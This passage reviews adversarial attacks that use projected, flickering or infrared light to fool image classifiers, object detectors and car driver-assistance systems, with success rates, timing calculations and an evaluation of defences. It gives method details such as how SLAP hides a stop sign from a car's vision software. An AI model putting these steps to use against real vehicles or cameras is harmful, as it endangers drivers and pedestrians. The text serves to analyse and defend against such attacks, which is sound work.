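The targeted success rate for *SPAA* was 42% to 98% in its own paper but only 7% here. The new viewpoints are probably the main reason, but Han and colleagues also used weaker patterns, and two of their three classifiers were newer models.

They then varied the number of viewpoints in the calculation, using three other objects.

| Viewpoints in the calculation | Non-targeted | Targeted |
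|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 69% | 21% |
| 9 | 79% | 29% |
| 12 | 83% | 39% |
| 18 | 91% | 51% |

Increasing the number of viewpoints from one to 18 multiplied the non-targeted rate by 1.8 and the targeted rate by 5. The patterns also became slightly stronger, which may explain a small part of the improvement. The targeted rate was still rising at 18 viewpoints, so more might help. Han and colleagues stopped at 18 because the software that calculates the camera positions can fail when it has to match too many photographs containing projected patterns.

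With 18 viewpoints, the targeted rate was 51% for these three objects and 32% for the five in the main test, so the choice of object and target matters a great deal. Most targets in the main test resemble the object, as a sweatshirt resembles a jersey. When Han and colleagues tried to get a teddy bear classified as "sunscreen", every method failed, which they attribute to the large difference in appearance and meaning between the two. The five-object averages exclude the teddy bear, so attacks with randomly chosen targets would probably succeed less than 32% of the time. A similar target doesn't guarantee success either, since the water jug was classified as a "coffeepot" in only 18% of trials.

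Both rates may include some errors that the light did not cause. If the classifier already gives a view from the far left an unusual label under plain grey light, that view counts as a non-targeted success. This is less likely in a targeted test, because the wrong label has to be the chosen one, but a jersey seen from the side might look like a sweatshirt anyway. Han and colleagues photographed the test views under grey light to measure how visible the patterns were. They could have used the same photographs to measure the error rate without an attack, but they do not report it.

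### What the attacker has to know

Gradient-based attacks require the classifier's weights, or at least those of a similar network. The other attacks use only the classifier's output. The table compares the projector attacks on these two points.

| Attack | Chosen labels | Information from the classifier | Information about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and Jasper | not tested | scores for every photograph | none in advance, but a camera with nearly the same view |
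| Hu and colleagues | not tested | label and true class's score | a picture of the object and its outline |
| OPAD | 31 of 64 | mostly gradients | six calibration photographs |
| *SPAA* | 61% to 90%, from one view | gradients | 500 training photographs |
| *CAPAA* | 19%, from new views | gradients of several classifiers | a trained PCNet |
| *VIPA* | 32%, from new views | gradients of several classifiers | photographs from 18 viewpoints |

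The attack by Hu and colleagues needs only the classifier's scores. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves towards the best pattern it has found and the best that any candidate has found. The search lowers the true class's score on simulated pictures with random changes in brightness, position and colour, so the attacker projects only the finished colour. The attack changed the label in all 74 indoor tests and in 92 of 112 outdoor tests on street signs.

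Their colour patterns for one network also fooled seven others that the program had never queried, in at least 91% of the physical tests. An attacker may therefore be able to develop a non-targeted attack on a substitute network, without access to the real one. It is unclear whether this holds for targeted attacks, because Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested unfamiliar classifiers only with non-targeted ones.

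Knowledge of the scene is easier to obtain, because the attacker can collect the calibration photographs without access to the classifier. But it holds only while the object and the equipment stay in place, so it is also easier to lose. Han and colleagues report that even a slight movement can misalign the pattern, and that they often had to start again.

No targeted attack in the table succeeded using scores alone. All 390 such attempts projected a single square, so they may have failed because of the square rather than the lack of gradients. An attacker without the classifier's weights could still train PCNet, which takes only a projector and a camera. The attacker could then test thousands of richer patterns on photographs that PCNet predicts and project only the best one. Hu and colleagues already search for non-targeted attacks in simulation, with a much cruder model of the light.

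## What makes a light attack transient

Two items on the 2018 list concern time: light attacks do not modify the object permanently, and they can be a transient effect at specified times. Nichols and Jasper also call the square on their toy car "visually perceptible but transient". Publications on light attacks use this word, or related ones such as "short-lived", for four different properties:

- The object is the same after the attack as before it.
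- The attacker chooses when the effect starts and stops.
- The effect lasts only a short time, such as a fraction of a second.
- The attack leaves little evidence.

In the strict sense, an effect is transient if it is present only while the attacker's light is on. This definition doesn't depend on how long the light stays on or who notices it.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the four properties to cases in which they come apart.

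| Case | Object unchanged afterwards | Attacker chooses start and stop | Brief | Little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker that the attacker removes after an hour | yes, if the glue comes off cleanly | yes, by visiting the object twice | no | depends on residue and witnesses |
| A lamp left on all night | yes | yes | no | no trace on the object, but passers-by can see the light |
| A flash that the victim's camera records | yes | yes | yes | no, if the system keeps the recording |
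| A square that bystanders see | yes | yes | only if the attacker keeps it short | no trace on the object, but there are witnesses |

The sticker shows that an attack can leave an object unchanged without using light. Light still has a practical advantage, because an attacker with a projector doesn't have to touch the object. Lovisotto and colleagues, who projected patterns onto a stop sign, note that the attacker only needs a line of sight to it. A sticker on the sign affects every car that passes while it is in place, which they compare to removing the sign altogether. An attacker with a projector could target a single vehicle.

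The lamp is transient in the strict sense even if it shines for ten hours, because its effect ends when someone turns it off.

Light attacks can leave evidence, because light can only fool a classifier if the camera captures it. Every successful attack therefore puts the pattern into at least one image, and whether an investigator can find it later depends on whether the system stores its images. Lovisotto and colleagues cautiously write in their abstract that projections leave "no obvious trace".

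### Timing in the 2018 experiment

Nichols and Jasper added light without altering the objects, but they do not report photographing any of them again under ambient light after the attack, so they did not measure whether the scores returned to their old values. They very likely would, since light from an office projector does not noticeably change paper or plastic in a few minutes.

The experiments did not test the part of the claim about timing. No trial switched the light on at a scheduled time, pulsed it or measured how quickly the label changed. The projector showed a new pattern for every photograph during the search, so a program can change the light on command. But the same program also took the photographs, which kept the light and camera synchronized. A victim's camera runs independently, and the attacker usually can't tell when it takes an image.

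An experimenter could run the missing test simply by filming an object continuously, switching on a pattern at random times for 30 milliseconds to a few seconds, and recording the predicted label for every frame before, during and after each pulse.

### How many frames a pulse reaches

A camera that records 30 frames a second starts a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds. A pulse of 100 milliseconds therefore reaches about three frames. The exact number depends on the exposure, the time for which the sensor collects light in each frame. For a pulse of length $D$, an exposure $e$ and a frame interval $T$, the average numbers of frames are

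$$\text{fully lit} = \frac{D-e}{T}, \qquad \text{fully or partly lit} = \frac{D+e}{T}$$

as long as the pulse is longer than the exposure. The webcam that Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure colours set its exposure automatically, to 33 milliseconds in their dimmest setting and 9 in their brightest. With these exposures, a 100-millisecond pulse fully lights 2.0 or 2.7 frames on average and reaches 4.0 or 3.3. A partly lit frame contains a weaker version of the pattern, which may not be enough to cause an error.

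A single lit frame can cause a mistake in a system that acts on each frame separately. A system that takes a majority vote over 15 frames, or half a second, would still return the right label if three votes were wrong. The attacker needs eight wrong votes. If every fully lit frame gets the wrong label, the light has to stay on for 242 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the exposure and on when the pulse starts relative to the frames. If the pattern works on only 80% of the lit frames, the attacker needs about ten lit frames, or around a third of a second.

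Averaging the scores has a similar effect. The 2018 toy car scored 0.89 for "automobile" without the square and 0.43 with it. With the square in three of 15 frames, the average would be 0.80, and the label would stay correct.

A very short flash can fall entirely between two exposures. At an exposure of 9 milliseconds, the sensor collects no light for about 24 milliseconds of every frame interval, so a 10-millisecond flash at a random moment has a 43% chance of going unrecorded. A dim scene suits the attacker better because the longer exposure leaves almost no gap.

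The webcam that Lovisotto and colleagues used took a few frames to adjust to new light, which complicates these figures. A three-frame pulse may end before the colours settle, although the attacker calculated the pattern from settled colours. The effect on the image may also outlast the light by a few frames while the picture recovers, so the researchers left ten frames without projection between any two colours they measured.

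### SLAP, the attack on a stop sign

Lovisotto and colleagues put the idea of transience into the name of their method: SLAP stands for "Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations". They wanted a car's vision software to miss a stop sign. The attack has four steps:

1. Project 27 colours onto the sign and film them with a webcam, which takes less than two minutes.
2. Train a small neural network $P$ to predict the colour in the camera's image from the colour of the sign and the projected colour.
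3. Use $P$ to simulate the lit sign in many road scenes, and search for the projector image that makes the target network miss it most reliably.
4. Project the finished image onto the real sign.

The search in step 3 looks for the projector image $w$ with the lowest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,m}\bigl[J\bigl(f(t+m\cdot P(x,w))\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda\,\lVert P(x,w)-x\rVert_p + \mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the sign, $t$ is a random road background, and $m$ places the lit sign into that background with a random size, angle and rotation. The program also varies the brightness. $J$ is the target network $f$'s score for "stop sign". The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large changes to the sign's appearance. $\mathrm{TV}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring cells, which the camera would blur.

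Averaging over random scenes lets a fixed pattern work on a moving car's camera. The pattern is a grid of 25 by 25 cells, each in a single colour, so that it still works at a distance. The search uses 50 rounds of 600 simulated images and, for the network Yolov3, takes less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

They attacked four networks. Yolov3 and Mask-RCNN are object detectors, which search a whole picture and draw a labelled box around each object. Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN are traffic sign classifiers, which receive only a cutout of the sign. The software shrinks this cutout to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, so these two networks are the most similar of the four to the 2018 classifier.

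An attack on a detector succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no "stop sign" box with a score above a threshold (0.4 for Yolov3 and 0.6 for Mask-RCNN). For the classifiers, the researchers say they counted predicted labels, but they also mention a threshold of 0.5. If they applied it, they may have counted some attacks as successes that only lowered the classifier's confidence and left "stop sign" as the top label. None of the attacks aimed for a particular wrong label.

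### Ambient light limits when the attack works

For the indoor tests, Lovisotto and colleagues placed a mid-range office projector two metres from a real stop sign. Its white light reached about 800 lux on the sign. They tested five levels of ambient light. The lowest was slightly dimmer than the normal lighting of their lecture theatre (180 lux), and they added a floodlight for the three highest. They filmed the sign with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side.

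The table shows the percentage of frames in which each network missed the sign under the pattern made for it. Lovisotto and colleagues tested between 3,438 and 7,862 frames for each pattern and light level. The second column compares the projector's 800 lux with the ambient light.

| Ambient light (lux) | Projector relative to ambient light | Yolov3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
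| 120 | 6.7 times | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 | 4.4 times | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 | 2.7 times | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 | 1.8 times | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 | 1.3 times | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

In dim light, the attack succeeded in over 99% of frames for every network except Mask-RCNN. At 600 lux, only Lisa-CNN was fooled in more than a fifth of frames. The success rate can drop steeply as the light gets brighter, as it did for Mask-RCNN between 180 and 300 lux. The researchers noticed that this network sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which projected colours don't change.

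A second table in the same paper, which compares defences, gives somewhat different attack success rates against the two undefended classifiers. At 600 lux, for example, the rate is 12.79% instead of 7.2% for Gtsrb-CNN and 69.05% instead of 57.5% for Lisa-CNN. The researchers do not explain the difference, but both tables show the same decline.

As in the 2018 trial, it matters how much of the effect comes from the pattern rather than the extra light. Lovisotto and colleagues do not report detection rates under plain projector light, but they tested every pattern on all four networks, which partly makes up for the missing control. At 120 lux, the pattern made for Yolov3 fooled Gtsrb-CNN in none of 4,587 frames, while the pattern made for Gtsrb-CNN fooled it in 99.9%. Extra light alone therefore did not cause Gtsrb-CNN's errors in the dim room.

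In brighter light, the pattern made for Gtsrb-CNN loses its advantage. At 440 lux, the patterns for the two detectors fooled Gtsrb-CNN in 40.3% and 41.1% of frames, almost as often as its own pattern (43.7%). At 600 lux, the Yolov3 pattern fooled it in 32.5% of frames, compared with 7.2% for its own. Some of these errors probably had other causes, such as glare from the floodlight or the network's poor recognition of bright, distant signs. Measuring how many would require a baseline without projection at every light level, but the indoor baseline covers only 180 lux.

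Ambient light also limits when an attacker can choose to act. Lovisotto and colleagues give the light level at sunrise or sunset as about 400 lux on a clear day and 40 lux on an overcast one, and they conclude that a daytime attack is feasible only on dark, overcast days or close to sunrise or sunset. The attacker can still choose the exact second to turn on the projector, but mostly within those conditions.

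A stronger projector moves this limit only slightly. If the light on the sign has to be 6.7 times as strong as the ambient light, the attacker needs 4,000 lux in 600 lux of ambient light, five times what the projector in the test supplied, and 120,000 lux on a sunny day with 18,000 lux, or 150 times as much. Supplying enough light is also harder from farther away. The researchers calculated that a $3,200 projector 7.5 metres away can supply the 800 lux that worked in dim light, and that a $44,379 projector can do so from up to 13 metres.

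### The road test

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested the attack from a moving car on a private road, shortly before sunset. They placed the projector about two metres in front of the sign, where the ambient light was about 120 lux, and drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. They reused the patterns from the 120-lux indoor test without measuring the colours again. A phone in the car filmed the sign from 18 metres away until it left the frame at about seven metres.

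The attack succeeded in all frames for the two sign classifiers and in over 77% for the two detectors. The headlights made no noticeable difference, although the researchers expect high beams to weaken the pattern. They conclude that an attacker could prepare a set of patterns in advance and switch between them as the light changes.

The projection was on throughout these recordings and the indoor ones. The researchers alternated light and darkness only before the attack, while they measured the colours. Their statement that an attacker can turn projections on and off as needed therefore describes a capability of projectors that they did not test during an attack.

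The road test shows how long a light aimed at one car would have to last. The car took 2.6 to 4 seconds to cover the 11 metres. At 50 km/h, it would take 0.8 seconds, or 24 frames at 30 frames a second. To hide the sign for the whole approach, the attacker would have to keep the light on for much longer than 100 milliseconds. The attack would still be short compared with a sticker that stays on the sign for weeks.

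### Split-second phantoms

Direct evidence on brief images comes from a different kind of attack. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) studied what they call phantoms, which are pictures of an object that an attacker projects or shows on a screen so that a driver-assistance system treats them as real. The system correctly recognises a picture of a stop sign, for example, but does not detect that it is only a picture. The attack does not change how the system classifies an existing object, so the results are evidence about timing but do not show that an adversarial pattern would work as quickly.

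The researchers tested two commercial systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. To find out how long a phantom must be visible, they projected a stop sign onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla. The projector showed 24 frames a second, and they displayed the sign for between one frame (about 42 milliseconds) and 24 frames (one second). The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

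The published figures for the shortest successful phantom differ. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues report that a 125-millisecond stop sign in a digital billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road. Elsewhere they give 500 milliseconds for the same demonstration. Kaspersky, a security company that reported on their work, gives about 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye system and 400 for the Tesla. These figures fit the projector test and suggest that the project page mistakenly assigns the Mobileye figure to the Tesla.

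On a camera with 30 frames a second, 125 milliseconds would be about four frames and 400 milliseconds about twelve. The car makers' software may well combine several frames before reacting, which would explain why a single frame is not enough. But the tests had no access to the internals of either system, so a slow camera or a slow detector could also be the reason.

These experiments timed how long the image was visible but did not synchronise it with the frames of the victim's camera. Not every test used a brief image. For example, a projected pedestrian that made the Tesla slow from 18 to 14 miles per hour was on the road as the car approached.

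Nassi and colleagues also write that phantoms leave no evidence at the attack scene, but evidence may remain elsewhere. The car may have stored the images, and an attacker who inserts a phantom into a billboard advertisement leaves an altered video file on the billboard's computer unless someone deletes it.

### Flicker within a single frame

Light can also change too quickly for people to see, yet leave a pattern in a photograph. Many inexpensive cameras have a rolling shutter, which means that the sensor exposes its rows one after another instead of all at once. If row $r$ starts to collect light at time $t_r$ and the exposure is $e$, its brightness is proportional to

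$$\int_{t_r}^{t_r+e} L(t)\,dt$$

where $L(t)$ is the strength of the light at each moment. Under a steady lamp, every row receives the same amount. Under a flickering one, rows that start at different times can receive different amounts, and the photograph has stripes.

Suppose a sensor reads 1,000 rows in 30 milliseconds and a lamp repeatedly turns on for half a millisecond and off for half a millisecond. The stripes repeat about every 33 rows. With an exposure of half a millisecond, some rows receive light throughout and others receive none. With an exposure of one millisecond, every row receives light for exactly half the time, and the stripes vanish. With an exposure of 9.5 milliseconds, the brightest rows receive only about 11% more light than the darkest. The attack therefore works best with short exposures, which cameras normally choose in bright scenes.

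In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) used this effect to attack an ImageNet classifier. They lit objects with LEDs that flickered so that the stripes would lead to a chosen wrong label. To make the flicker more reliable, they calculated it with a model of the camera and the lighting. To a person, the light looks ordinary. The abstract reports that their targeted attacks succeeded in up to 84% of attempts. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, cautions that the effect may depend on the camera's settings and the ambient light.

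Sayles and colleagues varied the light within a single camera frame. The attack as a whole can last much longer, since the lamp can flicker for hours without bystanders noticing. The flicker still leaves clear stripes in every recorded image, so it is easy but wrong to confuse what bystanders see with what the camera records.

Köhler, Lovisotto, Birnbach, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used a flickering laser to exploit the same shutter and tested how the disruption affects object detection. They demonstrated the attack on seven cameras, from cheap internet-connected models to semi-professional surveillance cameras. The laser shines into the camera instead of onto the object, so this is not a projected-light attack like the 2018 experiment.

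### Infrared lights that change with every frame

Of these attacks, the one timed most precisely from frame to frame also interferes most with the object. In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, You, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fixed nine infrared lights to a plastic plate that moved along a track. They changed the strength of each light between consecutive frames of a camera recording 30 frames a second. People can't see infrared light, but many cameras record it because they have no infrared filter.

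The target was not a classifier. Optical flow networks compare two consecutive frames and estimate how far each point has moved, usually on the assumption that an object keeps the same brightness. In one dimension, the assumption gives

$$I_x\,\Delta x + I_t = 0$$

where $I_x$ is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, $I_t$ is the change at a fixed pixel between the two frames, and $\Delta x$ is the movement. If brightness increases by 0.1 per pixel and a lamp makes a motionless object brighter by 0.3, the equation gives a movement of three pixels in the opposite direction. A network does not solve this equation directly, but changes in brightness can confuse it in a similar way.

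You and colleagues first searched for effective light levels with a genetic algorithm, a method related to differential evolution. They stopped the plate at each position on the track to give the search enough time. They then trained a small network to calculate the next set of levels from the previous one fast enough to keep up with the camera. They include a wait between patterns in their instructions for the live attack, but do not explain how an attacker without access to the camera would keep the lights synchronized with it.

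They measured success with a score that approaches 1 as the estimated motion disappears. Under attack, one of the two networks scored between 0.912 and 0.941, depending on its settings. Without an attack, the same network already scored between 0.813 and 0.900, probably because most of the picture does not move. The attack raised the score by 0.04 to 0.12.

When You and colleagues removed the part of the search that rewards large changes between frames, the score fell by about 0.03 for both networks, the largest loss from removing any single part. This drop is a rough measure of how much the timing mattered, and probably an underestimate, because the search still started from light levels that alternated between low and high.

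Ambient light also limited this attack, which worked best when the test lamps were at 30% to 70% of full strength. Above that range, the infrared lights added too little to the plate's brightness, and below it, the networks could not track the plate well even without an attack. Speed also mattered. One network's score fell from 0.929 at 6 cm per second to 0.838 at 33 cm per second.

The attacker can switch these lights off or change them thirty times a second, so their effect is transient in the strict sense. But someone has to attach them to the object first and take them off afterwards, as with the sticker.

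## Defences against projected light

A defender can try to stop a projected-light attack in the scene, the camera or the classifier, or when the system combines several outputs into a decision. Most defences against adversarial examples assume that the attacker edits image files. Lovisotto and colleagues note that defences against physical attacks have been studied much less, so it matters whether a given defence has been tested against a real projector.

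### Changing the scene

Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest that a defender could change the scene, either by keeping an object's key features close to the maximum brightness the camera can record or by constantly lighting the object with patterns chosen in advance. They propose both as topics for future research and did not test them.

A projector can do little to brighten a surface that is already saturated in the camera's image, but this protection lasts only while the camera's exposure stays fixed. A bright spot elsewhere in the view could make an automatic camera shorten its exposure, and the surface would then be dark enough in the image for a projected pattern to show. Saturation also removes detail, since two pale features that are both near maximum brightness look alike to the classifier.

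Adding constant light makes the attacker's light a smaller part of the total. In the stop sign tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, raising the ambient light with a single 60-watt LED floodlight weakened the attack on all four networks, though least on Lisa-CNN.

Installing a floodlight is cheap for one object in front of one fixed camera, but expensive for every stop sign in a city. The floodlight can also cause errors itself, since plain white light alone made the 2018 classifier mislabel the toy cat and the toy frog. A defender should therefore first measure the classifier's accuracy under the floodlight.

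The benefit of a constant pattern over constant plain light is less clear. The system could possibly compare each photograph with the expected pattern and raise an alarm if the light differs.

### Changing the camera

Each of the obvious camera defences works against one kind of light. A global shutter exposes all rows of the sensor at once, so a flickering lamp cannot cause stripes across the picture. An infrared filter blocks lamps like the ones You and colleagues attached to their moving plate, but it makes the camera less useful at night. Fixed exposure and colour balance prevent a lit patch from changing the rest of the photograph, but they produce poor pictures when daylight changes.

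None of these measures blocks a steady projector, because its visible light reaches the sensor like light from any other lamp. Changing the camera's sensitivity between pictures is also unlikely to help much, because OPAD's stop sign pattern worked over an eightfold range of ISO settings.

A depth sensor is a more expensive addition. Radar can confirm that an object stands at the roadside, but it cannot read the sign. Extra sensors help against projected pictures with no object behind them only if the software gives their readings priority over the camera's. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian in the tests by Nassi and colleagues had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras.

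### Training on varied light

Plain white light caused most of the fall in the ten-figurine trial, so the first remedy to test is data augmentation with more varied lighting. The training program randomly brightens, darkens and tints each picture and keeps the correct label. Training takes somewhat longer and accuracy on normal pictures may drop a little, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

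The technique assumes that the random changes resemble the light that the classifier will meet. In the one-channel formula, room light $a$ and uniform projector light $z$ turn a camera value $g$ into

$$g' = \min\Bigl(1,\; g\,\frac{a+z}{a}\Bigr)$$

so extra light multiplies the values instead of adding a constant. With $a = 0.4$ and $z = 0.6$, as in the earlier example, the factor is 2.5.

The usual brightness tests for CIFAR-10 classifiers brighten pictures differently from a projector. CIFAR-10-C, a widely used set of digitally corrupted test pictures, adds a fixed amount to the brightness of every pixel. The table compares this increase with the projector's and with the largest change allowed in the standard test of robustness to small digital perturbations (8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.03).

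| | Pale surface | Dark surface |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Projector adds 0.6 units of light | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Software adds 0.3 to the file | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Digital attack, highest possible value | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The software turns the dark surface grey, while the projector leaves it nearly black and makes the pale surface far brighter. A network that does well on the brightness test can cope with washed-out pictures, but a defender can infer little from this about how it handles strong light from one side. The test also applies the same change to every picture and does not search for the most harmful change.

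Tests with small digital perturbations do include a search for changes that fool the classifier, but the projector in the example changes the pale surface by about 15 times as much as those tests permit. The digital attacker, however, controls each pixel exactly, while a projector can produce only coarse patterns in a limited range of colours. The 75.28% for the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 survey could therefore overestimate or underestimate its accuracy under a projector. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, which covers 94 attacks, calls for standard benchmarks for physical attacks.

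A direct test would need little equipment. An experimenter could retrain the 2018 network on randomly lit pictures and repeat the ten-figurine trial. If the scores no longer fell under plain white light, the retraining would have removed the effect of brightness. Repeating the search for light patterns could then show the effect of a pattern alone, and whether the retrained network resists that too.

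### Three defences tested on real projections

Lovisotto and colleagues ran three published defences on their indoor videos of the stop sign, using the two traffic sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN.

The first defence, adversarial training, trains the network on deliberately damaged pictures as well as normal ones. For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ and loss $J$, the program makes a damaged copy

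$$x' = x + 0.2\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x,y)\bigr)$$

which moves every colour value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss. The network then learns from the loss on $x$ plus 0.2 times the loss on $x'$. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, the step is equal to 51 on the scale of 0 to 255, more than six times the limit in the standard CIFAR-10 test.

The second defence, input randomisation, randomly resizes and pads the picture, here up to 36 by 36 pixels, before the network classifies it. It is based on the assumption that the attack depends on the exact position of each pixel. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each network missed the sign. The rates without a defence differ slightly from those in the main SLAP results.

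| Ambient light (lux) | Gtsrb-CNN, no defence | Adversarial training | Random resizing | Lisa-CNN, no defence | Adversarial training | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.96% | 20.23% | 99.55% | 100.00% | 0.06% | 100.00% |
| 180 | 90.53% | 23.57% | 90.02% | 99.95% | 0.88% | 99.90% |
| 300 | 56.51% | 48.18% | 86.78% | 99.81% | 0.00% | 99.98% |
| 440 | 56.34% | 40.24% | 82.96% | 98.44% | 0.59% | 99.95% |
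| 600 | 12.79% | 10.91% | 51.37% | 69.05% | 0.04% | 95.71% |

Random resizing and padding did not help, and in brighter light they made the results much worse. The attack averages over many sizes and angles, so a small shift does not disrupt it. The extra errors probably have little to do with the projector. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that the original networks could not handle the padding because their training images were not varied enough.

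Adversarial training worked far better. The abstract's claim that it can thwart the attack by "up to 80%" matches the result for Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux, where the success rate fell by 79.73 percentage points. Against Lisa-CNN, the attack almost never succeeded at any light level. Accuracy on normal test pictures fell only slightly, from 98.47% to 98.08% for Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.9% to 95.55% for Lisa-CNN.

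However, the attacker in this test did not know about the defence. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated the patterns for the original networks, then trained new networks from scratch and tested them on the old videos. Some of the improvement may come from replacing the network, because a pattern made for one network can fail on another. At 120 lux, the pattern made for Lisa-CNN fooled the undefended Gtsrb-CNN in only 6.8% of frames, and the pattern made for Gtsrb-CNN fooled the undefended Lisa-CNN in 51.4%. The researchers did not test a network retrained in the same way but without the damaged pictures.

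In the tests at 120, 300 and 600 lux, patterns made for the other three networks never fooled the defended Gtsrb-CNN, but the pattern made for its undefended version did so in 16.1%, 43.1% and 7.5% of frames respectively. Glare and general brightness can hardly explain this difference, so the pattern must still exploit something that the two versions share. A pattern calculated for the defended network itself would probably succeed more often, but Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test one.

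### A detector that looks for patches

SentiNet, the third defence, tries to recognise an attack instead of classifying the sign correctly. It was built for stickers and other small patches, and it works in three steps:

1. Find the region of the picture that contributed most to the predicted label.
2. Copy this region onto other, harmless pictures and count how often it changes their labels.
3. Put a meaningless filling, such as noise or a checkerboard, in the same place to check whether covering that part of the picture is enough to cause errors.

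A defence can detect a patch by checking whether it makes the classifier assign the same label to many unrelated pictures. This method assumes that a small area causes the error, and it requires many extra classifications for each picture.

Lovisotto and colleagues used 100 harmless pictures to set SentiNet's threshold, 100 more for the copying step, and 100 attacked frames per setting. SentiNet missed between 93% and 100% of the attacked frames, depending on the network, the light level and the filling. The "over 95%" in the text matches the average of about 96%, but not every setting. A SLAP pattern covers the whole sign, so any region that SentiNet cuts out looks much like part of an ordinary stop sign.

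The small square of 2018 is closer to the kind of attack SentiNet is designed to detect, and the detector might catch it on a black base. It would be less likely to catch plain white light, which has no edge along which the detector could cut it out.

Keeping the network's weights secret gives only limited protection. Lovisotto and colleagues sent one frame per second to Google's commercial image recognition service, whose internals they did not know. At 120 lux, the service missed the sign in every tested frame under the patterns made for Yolov3 and Mask-RCNN, and in 72% to 77% of frames under the other two patterns. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 16% to 24% of frames. They excluded frames from more than six metres away, where the service usually failed even without an attack.

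### Combining frames and cameras

A system can also wait for several frames before it acts, so that a very short flash can't trigger an action by itself, but this delays its response. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres during the 15-frame majority vote in the earlier example.

Majority voting over frames reduces errors when most frames are correct and increases them when most are wrong. If each frame fails independently with a probability of 17.8%, the rate for Yolov3 at 600 lux, a vote over 15 frames fails about 0.2% of the time. If that probability is 77%, the two detectors' best result in the road test, the vote fails about 99% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors come in runs, and voting helps less in the first case than this calculation suggests.

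The vote can therefore help an attacker who leaves the projector on. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes such an attack, using false lane lines. The projector stands where the car should be on the track after five seconds, switches on at that moment and stays on for eight seconds. At 30 frames a second, the false lines can appear in 240 consecutive frames, and a rule that ignores brief changes will accept them.

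A second camera is more likely to help if it sees the object from a very different angle, as a small difference may not be enough. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues moved their camera by 30 degrees, the pattern for one camera position still made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The attack failed only when they zoomed out a long way. A flat sign helps the attacker because the pattern stays in the same place on the surface from every viewing angle.

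Patterns calculated for many viewpoints, such as those by Han and colleagues, weaken this defence further. But they caused arbitrary errors far more often than chosen ones, so two cameras will often return different wrong labels. A system could treat this disagreement as a warning, provided that it has a safe way to respond. It would also have to tolerate false warnings, since classifiers disagree about unusual views even without an attack.

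### A detector for projected pictures

For phantoms, where the attacker projects a picture of an object that is not there, Nassi and colleagues built a detector called GhostBusters. It checks each traffic sign that the car's software has found and decides whether the sign is real. Four small networks examine different clues:

- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign removed, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
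- The surface network looks for bricks, leaves or other textures showing through the sign.
- The light network checks whether the sign is unusually bright.
- The depth network uses the movement between frames to judge whether the scene has a foreground and a background.

A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four. Nassi and colleagues divided the task because a single network could rely on one obvious clue, such as brightness, and an attacker would then need to fake only that clue.

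The images used to train and test the GhostBusters detector show real signs, recorded while driving through a city at night, and phantom signs projected onto nine surfaces. About 20,400 images were used for training and 5,108 for testing. With the threshold set so that no real sign in the test caused a false alarm, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. The complete detector has about one million parameters and takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

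Seven sign detectors accepted 81.2% to 99.7% of the phantoms on their own, but almost none when GhostBusters checked their detections. Nassi and colleagues give the remaining rate as 0.01% in one place and as below 1% on average in another. The second figure fits better with a phantom detector that misses 0.6% of phantoms.

The test produced no false alarms, but they may still be too common for the road, where one could make the car ignore a real stop sign. If half of the test images showed real signs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 850 at 95% confidence. The recordings of real signs were also all made at night, so daylight would need a separate test.

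Nassi and colleagues tested the detector against an attacker who knows about it, using eight digital attacks that had access to its weights. On average, the combined detector was more than 50% more accurate than any of the four networks alone. An attack with a projector would be harder, because projected light cannot change the depth of the surface it falls on.

GhostBusters examines each sign without considering how long it appears, so leaving the projector on does not defeat it. However, it is designed to detect objects that an attacker has added, whereas SLAP hides a real one. If the car's software finds no stop sign, GhostBusters has nothing to check. If an attack instead changed the sign's label, the check would run, but the sign would have a real post, real surroundings and real depth, so only the light and surface networks could detect the attack.

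### Newer models

The 2018 classifier was small and could assign only ten labels. Vision-language models can describe a scene or answer questions about it, and they are trained on huge collections of pictures with text. These pictures include many kinds of lighting, so the models are a rough test of whether varied training removes the vulnerability to projected light.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, attacked them with a triangle of coloured light. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles of its corners. A genetic algorithm looked for the triangle with the lowest value of

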